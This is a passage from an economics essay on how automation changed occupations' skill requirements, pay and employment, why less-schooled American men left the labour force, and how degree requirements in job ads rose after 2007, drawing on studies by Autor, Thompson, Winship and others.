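Take a stockroom job whose hardest task has difficulty 0.4 and an accounts job whose hardest task has difficulty 0.8:

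| Machines do tasks up to difficulty | People who can do the stockroom job | People who can do the accounts job |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 20% |

When machines reach 0.3, workers in both jobs earn more. If a job has ten tasks and machines do four, the worker can spend a sixth of the day on each remaining task instead of a tenth, and produces more. When machines reach 0.5, the only tasks left in the stockroom job are ones anyone can do. More people take the job, and its pay drops to that of unskilled work. Machines still can't do the accounts clerk's hardest tasks, so her pay rises again.

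In the model, each advance in automation raises total output but makes some people worse off. Like Goldin and Katz's race model, it assumes there is no unemployment.

The table shows a gap between the model and how Autor and Thompson apply it. They say that removing easy tasks from an occupation reduces the number of people qualified for it, but the accounts job is open to the same 20% of people in both rows. In the model, employment in the accounts job falls only relative to employment in jobs that machines have opened to everyone. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that their data measure the average difficulty of a job's tasks, while the model depends on the hardest one. Removing easy tasks raises the average but doesn't change the hardest task.

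Entry becomes harder if the employer adds a more difficult task, or if it used to hire some people only for the easy tasks, as a large accounts office may have done with juniors who copied entries. The model assumes that everyone in an occupation does all of its tasks, which rules out the second case.

### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Computers took over many of the tasks of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks used to record transactions, reconcile bank statements and compile tables. With less of that to do, they spent more of their time on problems that needed specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks used to check stock against specifications, compile inventories and compute prices. Much of what remained was counting, weighing and shelving goods, which needed less training. Autor and Thompson estimate what happened to the two occupations, with pay adjusted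 for inflation:

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, number | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Accounting clerks, hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, number | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks in 1980 but about a third less than them in 2018. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts more bookkeeping clerks than Autor and Thompson do, but its figures also show a decline in their number.

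The inventory clerks fit the model well. Online shopping and larger warehouses probably increased the demand for them, but higher demand alone should have raised their pay. Instead, their pay fell as their numbers rose, which suggests that more people could do the work.

The decline in accounting clerks is harder to interpret. Autor and Thompson concede in a footnote that it may have another cause, which is that firms need only so much bookkeeping. If software lets one clerk do the work of two, a firm may keep only one, however many qualified people apply. The model excludes this possibility by assuming that customers buy much more of a service when it gets cheaper.

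Limited demand does not by itself explain why clerks' pay rose by 39%, but pay may have risen because firms kept their most capable clerks and let the others go. Autor and Thompson could not reliably separate changes in who held a job from changes in what the same person would earn in it. Training more people in accounting would have helped them into growing or at least well-paid work if that expertise was scarce, but if firms needed fewer clerks, the newly trained would have competed for a shrinking number of jobs.

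### How Autor and Thompson measured expertise

To test the model on 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson measured how much expertise each one required in 1977 and 2018. They used official descriptions of job tasks and assumed that descriptions of expert tasks use specialist words, which are rare in general use and mostly appear in one subject. "Luminance", for example, is almost a thousand times less common than "color". They took word frequencies from 60,000 samples of school and college texts and adjusted them with a list of words that nine- and ten-year-olds know, so that an uncommon but simple word like "mop" would not count as expert.

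The measure predicts pay quite well. In 2018, occupations that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 31 log points more, or roughly 36%. But some individual scores are odd. Dental assistants score as more expert than computer scientists, who earned more than twice as much, probably because dental assistants' task descriptions contain more technical terms. A physicist's task, "Devises procedures for physical testing of materials", scores low because all its words are ordinary.

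Autor and Thompson then used a language model to compare the meaning of task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and identify which tasks had disappeared, stayed or been added. File clerks, for instance, had stopped punching data onto cards and entered it into computers instead. Routine tasks fell from 50% of all listed tasks in 1977 to 32% in 2018. They made up two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared, while more than three-quarters of the new tasks involved abstract work such as analysis.

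Pay rose in occupations that lost easy tasks or gained hard ones, and fell relative to other occupations in those that lost hard tasks or gained easy ones. Employment moved in the opposite direction. When the level of expertise stayed the same, a 10% increase in the number of tasks in an occupation went with about 3% higher pay and 14% more workers.

Changes in expertise alone account for only 2–4% of the differences between occupations in pay and employment growth. Clerical and administrative jobs had the largest average increase in expertise, about 0.03 standard deviations per decade. Autor and Thompson estimate that an increase of that size goes with 0.6% higher pay and 1.6% fewer workers per decade. The number of accounting clerks fell by almost 10% per decade, so their expertise would have had to rise about six times as fast as the clerical average to explain the whole decline. Limited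 demand for bookkeeping is therefore a serious rival explanation.

Autor and Thompson also ran a test to isolate the effect of automation. They calculated how the average expertise in each occupation would change if all its routine tasks disappeared, and used this to predict changes in pay and employment after 1980. Pay changed as their model predicted, but employment did so only after they excluded four occupations that had shrunk dramatically: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators and lathe operators. The model assumes that every job contains some tasks machines cannot do, which gave them a reason for the exclusion. But people in these occupations were among the most likely to be displaced, and the model explains little about them.

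### Teaching factory workers to read

Job descriptions don't show whether workers have the skills required, but a few manufacturers found out in the 1980s when the requirements changed. *The Three R's on the Shop Floor* (Dreyfuss 1990) describes a Baldor Electric motor plant in Columbus, Mississippi. The company had installed a system that let one assembly line make a dozen different products, with computer-printed instructions for each. The instructions for some motors clearly told workers not to weld the shaft to the rotor, but some did so anyway. Baldor's chairman went to the plant and found that many of its experienced workers could not read.

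These workers had held factory jobs for years without reading, because on a line that made one product they could learn by watching someone else. New technology then made reading necessary, as the literacy analogy claims, but this happened about a century after nearly everyone in England had learned to sign their name. Baldor promised not to dismiss anyone who signed up for classes. Of the 105 employees who volunteered for testing, 80 needed help.

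Motorola, which made pagers, mobile phones and semiconductors, had a similar problem on a larger scale. In 1981, in response to Japanese competition, it began a drive to improve quality tenfold. According to NIST's *Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award 1988 Winner*, its eventual target was no more than 3.4 defects per million products. Employees throughout the company had to record defects, and more and more jobs came to involve statistical methods. Workers who could not handle fractions would have struggled with this even without new machines, so part of the new requirement came from management methods rather than technology.

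When Motorola tested 200 employees for jobs at a new automated phone factory in Schaumburg, Illinois, only 25 passed. By 1990 the company required fifth-grade mathematics, including simple fractions, and seventh-grade reading, enough to follow instructions in order. New applicants had to pass tests, and existing employees had to meet the same standard when they moved to a new job. At any time, between 700 and 1,000 of its 25,000 American production workers were taking basic classes.

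More than half of the people in these classes were born abroad, so some of them probably needed English more than schooling. Dreyfuss reports that Motorola based the lessons on the workers' jobs. Workers calculated how many circuit boards they had put through a machine and how many were left, rather than how many pounds of grapes they could buy for $3.

Motorola also opened a laboratory to introduce automation to assembly workers, many of whom had never touched a computer. Cheng's *Hands-On Learning at Motorola* (1990) describes the course. After a two-hour introduction, trainees worked in pairs at a small robot. They first pressed a key to make its gripper measure a plastic part, and later programmed the robot to pick up and move a block. At the end, each trainee programmed a miniature factory to make a memo holder engraved with their name. The equipment was deliberately smaller and simpler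 than industrial machinery because the trainers thought beginners needed confidence first.

Motorola spent more than $170 million on training between 1983 and 1987, most of it on training other than basic skills. That is about $340 a year for each of the 99,000 people it employed in 1988. In 1993 it spent 4% of its payroll on training, compared with an average of 1.2% in American industry, according to *At ‘Motorola U,’ School Leaders Learn Corporate Lessons* (Stricherz, 2001).

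Few employers did as much. In a survey of 1,000 smaller companies that Dreyfuss cites, 6% had tested employees for basic skills, and only a quarter of those required people who failed to take a course. Hollenbeck and Anderson, in *Workplace Education Programs in Small and Medium-Sized Michigan Firms*, found that employers thought 25–40% of their production workers lacked some basic skills, but very few of those workers could get lessons at work. Other firms avoided the problem by mechanising entry-level jobs to simplify them. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Corporations take aim at the high cost of worker illiteracy*, an Indiana University researcher said this left workers stuck, because the next job up was then too hard for them. A plant manager in Nebraska said that people who could not keep up often quit or were fired.

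The Motorola case does not show how the retrained workers fared in the long run. By 2001 the company wanted new employees to have ninth- or tenth-grade mathematics, well above its 1990 minimum for production workers, though the two standards may not have applied to the same jobs. In the five months before May 2001 it announced 22,000 layoffs from a workforce of 147,000. Stricherz does not say how many of those workers had taken the basic classes, but the classes could not protect them from a fall in the company's sales.

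### Losing a job when the requirements have changed

The computer era did not bring mass unemployment. The American unemployment rate averaged about 7% in 1980 and 4% in 2018, although by then many less-educated men had stopped looking for work. In *How computer automation affects occupations*, James Bessen compared detailed occupations since 1980 and found that those using computers grew faster than others. But they partly replaced other occupations, and the new skills were costly to learn.

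Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used online job advertisements to measure how much each occupation's requirements for computer and software skills grew between 2007 and 2017. They compared this growth with data from a US government survey of displaced workers. Workers who had lost jobs in the occupations whose requirements grew most suffered the largest falls in earnings. They attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change.

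Braxton and Taska found that the losses came mainly from people who changed occupation. For example, a drafter who has worked with older software might lose her job and find that other firms are hiring only drafters who know a newer program. She then takes work that pays less and uses skills she already has. Unlike Alexander's office manager, who could not get into nursing without a degree, she is kept out of an occupation she has already worked in.

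The estimate relies on job advertisements, and employers may list more skills when they have many applicants, as they did after the recession that began at the end of 2007. Occupations with fast-rising computer requirements may also differ in other ways that affect earnings after a layoff, such as having better-paid workers to begin with. The 45% figure suggests that changed requirements matter a good deal, but it is probably not a precise share.

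Most people whose occupation declines are never laid off. In *Individual consequences of occupational decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023) followed the whole Swedish population, focusing on workers aged 25 to 36 in 1985. They counted an occupation as declining if employment in the matching American occupation fell by more than 25% between 1984 and 2016. Typists, seamstresses and machine fitters qualified. About 13% of Swedish employees worked in declining occupations in 1985.

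They compared these workers with others of the same sex, age, education, income and county, and added up everyone's earnings from 1986 to 2013:

| Comparison | Lost earnings | Lost years of employment |
|---|---|---|
| With similar workers in all other occupations | about 5% | about 2% |
| With similar workers in similar occupations and industries | about 2% | about 1% |
| Lowest-paid third of each declining occupation | 8–11% | not given |

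A loss of 2–5% over 28 years equals seven to seventeen months of average pay. For the lowest-paid third, the loss is more than two years' pay.

Edin and colleagues found that unemployment accounted for about a third of the lost employment, and time in retraining for just under a tenth. Workers who were middle-aged in 1985 retired slightly earlier. Losses were larger during recessions. The same was true for young women in American cities that replaced their telephone operators.

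The worst-paid typists lost most, contrary to the simplest economic theory. If anyone could change occupation freely, the best typists should have lost most, because a mediocre typist might do just as well as a cashier but an excellent one probably would not. Edin and colleagues explain the result by assuming that able people find new work faster. The worst-paid typists then have the fewest good alternatives and the most difficulty reaching them.

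The Swedish and American findings are compatible because they describe different groups. If one worker in ten in a declining occupation is laid off and loses 30% of her earnings, and the other nine lose nothing, the average loss is 3%. Sweden had strong unions and spent heavily on retraining, which may have kept the losses down. But Edin and colleagues found similarly modest average losses in the United States, though with less precision.

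### Who gets new kinds of work

Later entrants can benefit from the new jobs that a technology brings. In a 2024 study, Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller measured these jobs by tracking new titles in the Census Bureau's index of occupations. Autor and Thompson checked their own measure against those titles and found that occupations that gained tasks also tended to gain new titles.

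In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) used census records from 1940 and 1950 and survey answers from 2011 to 2023 to study who does new work. They found that younger and better-educated people get more of it, even among workers in the same detailed occupation and industry. About 18% of American workers in 2011–2023 held jobs that had not existed before 1970, according to the MIT Stone Center's summary of the study. Workers under 30 were the most likely to have such a job, and those aged 55 to 64 the least. People with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely than high school graduates to have one.

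A gap of 2.9 points is fairly small, but the kind of new work differed much more. In 1950 much of it was in factories and offices and was often open to people without a degree. By 2011–2023 the largest share was in professional and managerial jobs, which mostly went to graduates. New work for people without a degree was more often in health and personal services, and it tended to pay less and be less specialised than the earlier factory and office jobs.

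New work paid more on average than existing work for people with similar characteristics. This pay advantage was larger for newer kinds of work and shrank as more people acquired the skills, much as clerks' pay advantage shrank when high schools produced more graduates. It was four times as large for jobs that arose from new technology as for other new jobs, such as conference planning. Part of the advantage may reflect ability that the surveys did not measure, since employers may choose unusually capable people for unfamiliar work.

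Governments can also create new work where people already live. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large factories in many counties. In 1940, new work was no more common there than in similar counties. By 1950, new work's share of employment was 0.35 percentage points higher, and the difference in manufacturing was about twice as large. People living in those counties in 1940 were more likely to be in new work ten years later, so the new jobs did not all go to people who moved in.

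## Less-schooled men who left the labour force

The share of prime-age American men (those aged 25 to 54) who had a job or were looking for one peaked at 98% in 1954. It had fallen to 88% by 2016, according to Job Market Monitor's *The decline in prime-age male labor force participation in US* (2016), which summarises a report by President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. It was 92% in 2000 and 89% in 2025, according to the American Institute for Boys and Men's *What’s really going on with men and work?*, so two-thirds of the fall since 1954 came before 2000. Bengali, Daly and colleagues (2025), in *Pulled Out or Pushed Out?*, estimate that about five million more prime-age men would have been in the labour force in 2023 if participation had stayed at its 1960 rate.

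Schooling made almost no difference to participation in 1964. The first two rows of the table come from the Council and the third from Bengali and colleagues:

| Year | Men with a high school diploma or less | Men with a college degree |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 97% | 98% |
| 2015 | 83% | 94% |
| 2023 | about 84% | about 94% |

Killingsworth warned in 1963 that demand was turning against workers with little schooling. Among US-born men without a college degree, the share outside the labour force rose from 4.2% in 1960 to 10.6% in 2000 and 14.8% in April 2025. These figures come from *Working-Age, but Not Working, 1960 to 2025*, published by the Center for Immigration Studies, which wants less immigration.

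Figures for men of all ages overstate the recent decline in labour force participation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that 67% of men aged 16 and over were working or looking for work in April 2026, down from 73.5% two decades earlier. The American Institute for Boys and Men calculates that ageing explains five of the seven percentage points lost since 2000.

The decline also affected men who never lost a job in mid-career. Bengali and colleagues found that each generation was more likely to be outside the labour force than the one before it, at almost every age. Some of the youngest were still studying, which explains part of the gap, and that part disappears by about age 40. But between 1990 and 2024, the share of young men neither in school nor looking for work rose from 4% to 8%.

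### What the unemployment rate leaves out

People who stop looking for work drop out of the unemployment rate altogether. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes these averages for Americans aged 25 to 54 in 2025:

| Schooling | Unemployment rate | Participation rate | Share with a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 6.6% | 68.8% | 64.3% |
| High school diploma only | 4.7% | 77.9% | 74.2% |
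| Some college | 3.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 2.6% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

The unemployment rate was four points higher for people without a diploma than for college graduates, but the share with a job was 23 points lower. Of every 100 people without a diploma, about 36 had no job, and only four or five of those counted as unemployed. The table includes women, who more often stay at home to raise children, so the gap for men alone may be different.

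The unemployment rate can fall even while jobs disappear. In November 2026 American employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet unemployment fell to 4.0% because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). One economist called the figures "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who wanted to work already had jobs.

In August 2026, 5.7 million people outside the labour force told interviewers that they wanted a job, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). They did not count as unemployed because they had not looked for work in the previous four weeks or could not start a job. Counting them would have raised the unemployment rate from 4.1% to about 7.2%.

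### The changing make-up of the low-schooled group

In 1952, 57% of the American labour force had no high school diploma. In 2025, only 7% of people aged 25 to 54 lacked one. Leaving school early was typical for men in the 1930s, but men who do so now are more likely to have a problem, such as poor health or difficulty learning, that would also make it hard to keep a job. Comparing men without diplomas in the two periods therefore overstates how much worse things have become for similar men.

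Suppose a researcher ranks 100 men by how easily they can find and keep work, and that the men without diplomas are always the lowest-ranked. There are 60 of them in the 1950s and ten today. The totals of three and eleven men outside the labour force match the actual rates for the 1950s and 2023, and the other numbers are invented:

| Men outside the labour force | 1950s | Today, if only schooling had changed | Today, with a real decline |
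|---|---|---|---|
| Among the lowest-ranked 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Among the next 50 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Among the top 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Among all 100 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Rate for men without a diploma | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Rate for the lowest-ranked 60 | 5% | 5% | 17% |

In the middle column, the rate for men without a diploma quadruples although no man has changed his behaviour. In the last column it rises by 35 points, but the rate for the lowest-ranked 60, a comparable group in both periods, rises by only 12 points.

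The Council avoided the worst of this problem by grouping men without diplomas with high school graduates. That group has shrunk too, from most of the workforce in the 1960s to a third of people aged 25 to 54 in 2025, so the fall from 97% to 83% is probably overstated. But the changing make-up of the groups cannot explain why participation fell among prime-age men as a whole.

Bengali and colleagues compared men of different generations after adjusting for age, race, marriage, place and other characteristics. Among men born between 1928 and 1945, those with degrees were 6.5 percentage points less likely to be outside the labour force than those with a high school education or less. Among Millennials, born between 1981 and 1996, the gap was 7.6 points. This increase is much smaller than the raw figures suggest, partly because the data begin in 1976, when the gap had already opened, and follow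 Millennials only to age 42. Adjusting for marriage may also hide some of the effect, if poor job prospects make men less likely to marry.

### Falling demand for less-schooled men

The Council's economists mainly blamed falling demand for less-schooled men. They argued in VoxEU that if these men had chosen to work less, employers would have had to pay more to attract the rest. Instead, high school graduates' wages fell from over 80% of college graduates' wages in 1975 to under 60% in 2014.

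Scott Winship, a former Brookings Institution scholar, replied that this ratio can fall because graduates' pay has risen. In *Declining Prime-Age Male Labor Force Participation* (Winship 2017), he calculated that hourly pay at the 20th percentile of working men rose by 10% after inflation between 1967 and 2015. But all of that growth came between 1967 and 1973, a period for which he had to assume that low-paid men's earnings grew as fast as the median. From 1973 to 2015, pay at the 20th percentile fell by 5%. Winship also concedes that the figures leave out men who had stopped working, and that including them might have shown a fall over the whole period.

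Low pay seems to explain only part of the decline. The Council found that in American states where the lowest-paid tenth of workers could earn $1,000 more a year, the participation rate of prime-age men was 0.13 percentage points higher. At that rate, a $5,000 rise would restore only 0.65 of the 8.3 points lost between 1965 and 2016. Comparisons between states may understate the effect of a fall in pay that lasts for decades.

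The evidence of what reduced demand is more direct for the years after 1999. *Explaining the Decline in the US Employment-to-Population Ratio* (Abraham and Kearney, 2020) reviewed research on both sexes up to 2018 and found that, apart from the ageing of the population, Chinese imports and industrial robots had the largest measurable effects. These help explain the last third of the fall among prime-age men but not the earlier part. Imports can close a factory that has not changed its machines or hiring standards, so only some of these losses resemble the change the literacy analogy describes.

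Less-schooled men may also have lost jobs to better-schooled ones. In an article republished by the World Economic Forum (2016), an economist describes a "cruel game of musical chairs", in which workers who lose mid-level jobs take lower-level ones and push out the people who held them. Thurow's queue would produce the same result. After nearly every recession between 1965 and 2016, the share of prime-age men in work did not regain its previous peak before the next recession began. Bengali and colleagues note that the recovery from the pandemic was an exception.

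In a 2018 working paper, Abraham and Kearney list occupational licensing among the possible causes for which the evidence was inconclusive, along with opioids, better video games and other home entertainment, and changing social norms. Scott Alexander's conjecture that credential requirements keep displaced workers out of new trades therefore remains largely untested for these men.

### Disability, prison and family

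The Council and Winship disagree most about disability benefits. Between 1967 and 2014, the share of prime-age men receiving Social Security Disability Insurance, the main federal programme, rose from 1% to 3%, while their labour force participation fell by 7.5 points. The Council estimated that the benefits could explain at most 0.3 to 0.5 points of that fall.

Winship included other disability programmes and counted only men who were both receiving benefits and outside the labour force. That group grew by 3.3 points between 1970 and 2013, or 40% of the 8.1-point rise in non-participation. The effect of the benefits depends on how many recipients would otherwise have worked. In one of its calculations, the Council assumed a third, the employment rate of disabled men without benefits. Winship thinks 80–90% is more realistic for the men whom looser rules brought into the programme. Applied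 to his 3.3 points, the Council's assumption gives an effect of about 1.1 points and Winship's about 2.8, or between a seventh and a third of the rise.

Neither assumption is well established. The Council's other estimate came from a study that compared applicants assigned to generous judges with those assigned to strict ones. Winship objects that many rejected applicants stay out of work so that they can apply again. Of the applicants who had no benefits three years after a judge took their case, 40% received them within the next decade.

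Worsening health does not seem to be the main cause, although illness and disability are the reasons prime-age men most often give for being outside the labour force. In 2014 death rates in this age range were mostly lower than in earlier decades, men reported about as much head, neck and back pain as in 1997, and work had become less physically demanding. Winship concludes that disability benefits became easier to get and more attractive compared with low-paid work. The average recipient got about as much as a full-time minimum-wage worker earned after tax, plus health insurance. If he is right, falling pay and disability benefits partly overlap as explanations, because a man who can earn little has more reason to apply.

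Prison records probably account for a smaller share. Many states bar former prisoners from certain jobs, and by one estimate the Council cites, 6–7% of prime-age men in 2008 had been in prison at some time. If a record made a man 20 percentage points more likely to leave the labour force, which is only a guess, prison records would explain about 1.3 points. Current prisoners do not affect the participation rate because the official figures omit them.

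Less than a quarter of prime-age men outside the labour force had a working spouse in 2014, a smaller share than 50 years earlier, so most could not have been relying on a wife's pay. Winship points out that the number with a working spouse could still have risen a lot, because the whole group grew, and that four in five of the men lived in a household with some income from work or other private sources. But Bengali and colleagues found that men who lived with someone who had a job were less likely to be outside the labour force, though the difference was small or absent for fathers.

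Staying unmarried may do more to keep men out of the labour force than having a wife who works. Ariel Binder and John Bound argued in 2019 that falling demand for labour could not alone explain the decline in participation, and suggested that men had less reason to work because fewer were forming stable families. According to Bengali and colleagues, 34% of Baby Boomers were unmarried at ages 25 to 42, compared with 59% of Millennials. Unmarried men were about five or six percentage points more likely to be outside the labour force than similar married men. If marriage itself causes that difference, the fall in marriage explains 1.2 to 1.5 points of the decline in participation. But employers and potential wives may prefer the same men, in which case it explains less.

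### Whether the men want jobs

Winship thinks the main cause of the rise in non-participation is that men have become less interested in work. In 2014 only about a quarter of prime-age men outside the labour force said they wanted a job, and 3% had given up looking because they thought they would not find one. The growing number who wanted a job accounts for about a quarter of the rise. He found that counting men who wanted a job as unemployed raised the unemployment rate but hardly changed its trend.

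The Council had reported that the share of inactive men who wanted a job fell sharply in the 1990s. Winship found that this was largely an error, because in 1994 interviewers stopped asking the question of men whose disability would keep them from working for six months. On a consistent measure, the share had hardly changed since the 1970s. This correction weakens his own case, because one would expect the share to have fallen if men had lost interest in work.

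Whether a man says he wants a job also depends on which jobs he can get. Suppose a man would take any job that pays at least $18 an hour. When the local factory pays $20, he works there. After it closes, the best offer is $14 from a warehouse, so he moves in with his brother and tells an interviewer that he does not want a job. His preferences have not changed, but the interviewer never asks whether he would take a job at $20. Winship's finding that only about a quarter of inactive men say they want a job is therefore compatible with falling demand for labour, although it suggests that creating more jobs at current wages would not bring most of them back.

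Poor job prospects may also change what the next generation expects. In *‘Nobody Wants to Work Anymore’*, Levin and Vidart (2026) found that men who grew up while the men around them did badly in the labour market were less likely to work or look for work as adults. In an earlier version, Levin and Vidart (2025) linked individual men's work histories to male wages in their birth states. The effect persisted among men who had moved to another state, so local job shortages are unlikely to explain it, though poor schools in the home state might. Fortune (2026) reports that childhood experience accounted for nearly all of the effect.

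Levin and Vidart conclude that a temporary fall in demand can cause a lasting fall in the supply of workers. On that view, a factory closure in 1982 could reduce participation in 2010 among men who were children at the time. In an interview with Marketplace, *Why are so many men opting out of the labor force?* (2026), Levin also mentioned other causes, including disability payments and growing acceptance of men who don't work or who live with their parents.

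Men outside the labour force are often poor, but how many are poor depends on the measure. By the official measure, 36% were poor in 2014, up from 28% in 1968. Winship counted food stamps, tax credits and a live-in partner's income, and found that the share had fallen from 32% in 1969 to 24% in 2013. Even on his figures, the typical man's family had $28,000 a year after taxes and benefits.

### Other rich countries

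Other rich countries had computers, robots and Chinese imports too, but participation among prime-age men fell less in most of them. Between 1990 and 2014 the United States had the second-largest fall in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and ended with the third-lowest rate of 34 members, above only Italy and Israel. Krause and Sawhill (2017), in *What We Know and Don't Know About Declining Labor Force Participation*, also found a sharper fall in the United States, mainly among native-born men with a high school education or less.

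Part of the difference comes from how the statistics classify people without jobs. Many European countries had higher unemployment, meaning more of their jobless men were still looking for work and so counted as part of the labour force. When the Council's economists counted all prime-age men without a job, the United States looked less unusual, though still worse than the median country. Several other countries were also recovering more slowly from the 2008 recession, which made the American figures look better.

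The economists think institutions affected how many men left the labour force. The United States made it easy to hire and fire, which should help people find work, but it spent only 0.1% of national income on job training and job-search help, compared with an OECD average of 0.6%. It also imprisoned people at nearly five times the average rate. The economists caution that this comparison does not by itself explain the gap.

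## Degree requirements in job advertisements, 2007–2026

American employers required a bachelor's degree in 23% of their online job ads in 2007 and 34% in 2010, just after a severe recession. Blair and Deming (2020), in *Structural Increases in Demand for Skill after the Great Recession*, calculated both shares from the text of the ads. Berg and Collins had judged such changes from occasional surveys and government ratings of jobs. Economists can now use ads to compare what employers wanted for the same job in different years and places, but they disagree about why those requirements changed.

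### What the ads can show

Most of this research relies on data from one company, Burning Glass Technologies, now called Lightcast. Its software gathers ads from more than 40,000 job boards, newspapers and employers' websites, removes duplicates, and records the job title, location, education, experience and skills listed in each ad.

A job ad shows what an employer hoped to get, not who applied or was hired, and it can leave requirements out. In 2019, employers specified a bachelor's degree in only 38% of ads for registered nurses, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Emerging Degree Reset* (2022), although nearly three-quarters of nurses have one. The job site Indeed's research arm, the Hiring Lab, found that about a third of ads for physicians and surgeons list nothing higher than a bachelor's degree. Employers presumably assume that nobody without medical training will apply.

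The ads also cover only part of the labour market, and that part has changed. By one estimate, employers posted 60–70% of vacancies online in 2012, and management and finance jobs were over-represented. Blair and Deming counted about 900,000 combinations of employer, occupation and city in the 2007 ads and about six million in the 2019 ads. The new combinations were less likely to require degrees, so the share of ads requiring one fell from about 32% in 2012–17 to 27% in 2018–19. The fall disappeared when Blair and Deming compared ads within the same occupation, and the share rose to 37% by 2019 when they compared ads from the same employer for the same occupation in the same city.

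The company has no data for 2008 or 2009, so nobody can tell from its ads when during the recession employers changed their minds.

### The gap between ads and workers

Fuller and Raman (2017), in *Dismissed by Degrees*, used 26 million job ads from 2015 to study "degree inflation", their term for a rising demand for degrees in jobs that had not needed one. For each occupation, they compared the share of ads that asked for a degree with the share of current workers who had one. For supervisors of production workers, 67% of ads asked for a degree, while 16% of current workers had one. For bookkeeping clerks, 46% of ads asked for a degree, 27 points more than the share of clerks who had one.

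They then multiplied each gap by the number of people in the occupation. There were about 603,000 production supervisors, so a gap of 51 points put 308,000 jobs "at risk". The total across all the occupations they studied was 6.2 million. It counts workers who might not qualify for their own job at another firm, not workers who had lost their jobs.

A gap in one year between the schooling that job ads ask for and the schooling that workers have does not show that requirements rose. Many supervisors in 2015 had started work decades earlier, when fewer people went to college, so a gap would exist even if employers had wanted the same schooling for twenty years. The share of office supervisor ads asking for a degree barely changed, from 71% in 2010 to 70% in 2015.

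Employers also followed their ads for office supervisors loosely. If a tenth of supervisors had left each year and employers had filled 70% of the vacancies with graduates, as the ads implied, the share with a degree would have risen from 31% in 2010 to about 47% in 2015. It rose only to 34%. Either employers hired many people without degrees, or they promoted existing staff without advertising.

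Employers listed nearly the same skills whether or not they asked for a degree, which is Fuller and Raman's best evidence that the degree was unnecessary. For office supervisors, nine of the ten most commonly listed skills were the same. However, employers who wanted a degree offered an average of $65,200 a year, 28% more than those who did not. Some of them may have been filling jobs with more responsibility, which a list of skills such as "budgeting" and "scheduling" would not show.

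Fuller and Raman also surveyed 600 managers, together with the consultancy Accenture and Grads of Life, which encourages firms to hire young people who are out of school and work. Of the managers, 61% agreed that their firm rejected people with the right skills and experience because they had no degree. When managers compared recent graduates with experienced non-graduates in the same job, 49% saw no difference in productivity, 31% thought the graduates were more productive and 19% thought the non-graduates were. Because the non-graduates had experience, this does not show that a school leaver without it would do as well as a recent graduate.

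### When applicants are plentiful

In a job queue like Thurow's, employers can ask for more schooling whenever the queue gets longer. *Upskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, 2020) tested this with job ads from 2007, 2010 and 2012, checking whether employers raised their requirements more in states the recession hit harder.

In a fuller draft, Modestino and colleagues report that, within the same detailed occupation, the share of ads requiring a degree rose by 0.64 percentage points for each one-point rise in a state's unemployment rate. At that rate, the share would rise by about 4.5 points in a state where unemployment rose by seven points, and by about 1.9 points where it rose by three. The share of ads requiring at least four years' experience rose by 0.84 points for each one-point rise in unemployment.

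Modestino and colleagues still found a 0.5-point effect on degree requirements when they compared ads for the same job title at the same firm in the same state, so a change in which firms were hiring during the slump cannot fully explain the pattern. They found similar results in a Minnesota survey that asks employers directly about their vacancies.

Unemployment might also rise in places where firms are changing their technology for other reasons. To rule this out, Modestino and colleagues used the withdrawal of American troops from Iraq and Afghanistan, which brought an extra 200,000 to 300,000 veterans into the labour force each year. Veterans often become police officers, security guards, aircraft mechanics or logistics specialists, so the withdrawal added more job seekers in some occupations than in others. Because veterans might move to where the jobs are, the researchers assigned them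 to states by birthplace. Employers raised requirements more in the states and occupations that received more veterans, by about as much as the other estimates implied.

Modestino, Shoag and Ballance conclude that rising unemployment explains 18–25% of the increase in requirements between 2007 and 2010. An earlier version of their paper (2015) put the share at about 30%. Both figures may be too low, because they rest on differences between states. If a national chain added a degree requirement to all its ads in 2010 because it had plenty of applicants everywhere, its requirements would rise equally in every state, and the change would not show up in the comparison.

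### Recessions and new technology

Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn used the same company's job-ad data and reached a different conclusion. They predicted how badly the recession would hit each city from its mix of industries beforehand. A city with many car plants, for example, would do badly if car making shrank nationally. Employers in the harder-hit cities raised their requirements more and kept them high after the recovery began. Requirements also rose along with investment in computers, particularly in routine office occupations.

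Hershbein and Kahn argue that firms put off reorganising work until a recession and then do it all at once. In the Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, they warn that many workers can then find their skills out of date at the same time. Literacy in Victorian England, by contrast, rose over generations.

Blair and Deming repeated the comparison between cities with ads up to 2019. By 2010, requirements had risen by about seven points in the cities the recession hit least and ten points in those it hit hardest. This difference disappeared after 2011, as one would expect if it came from a temporary surplus of applicants, but requirements did not return to their 2007 level anywhere.

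Blair and Deming therefore think most of the increase reflected a lasting rise in employers' need for skill. The pay advantage of college graduates also held roughly steady after 2005, although their numbers grew quickly. In Goldin and Katz's race model, this means demand for graduates grew about as fast as supply.

But a requirement can also last out of habit, or because nobody tests it, as in Spence's model. To tell whether a requirement lasted because of technology or habit, one needs to know if the work in these jobs had changed.

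### Which occupations kept the higher bar

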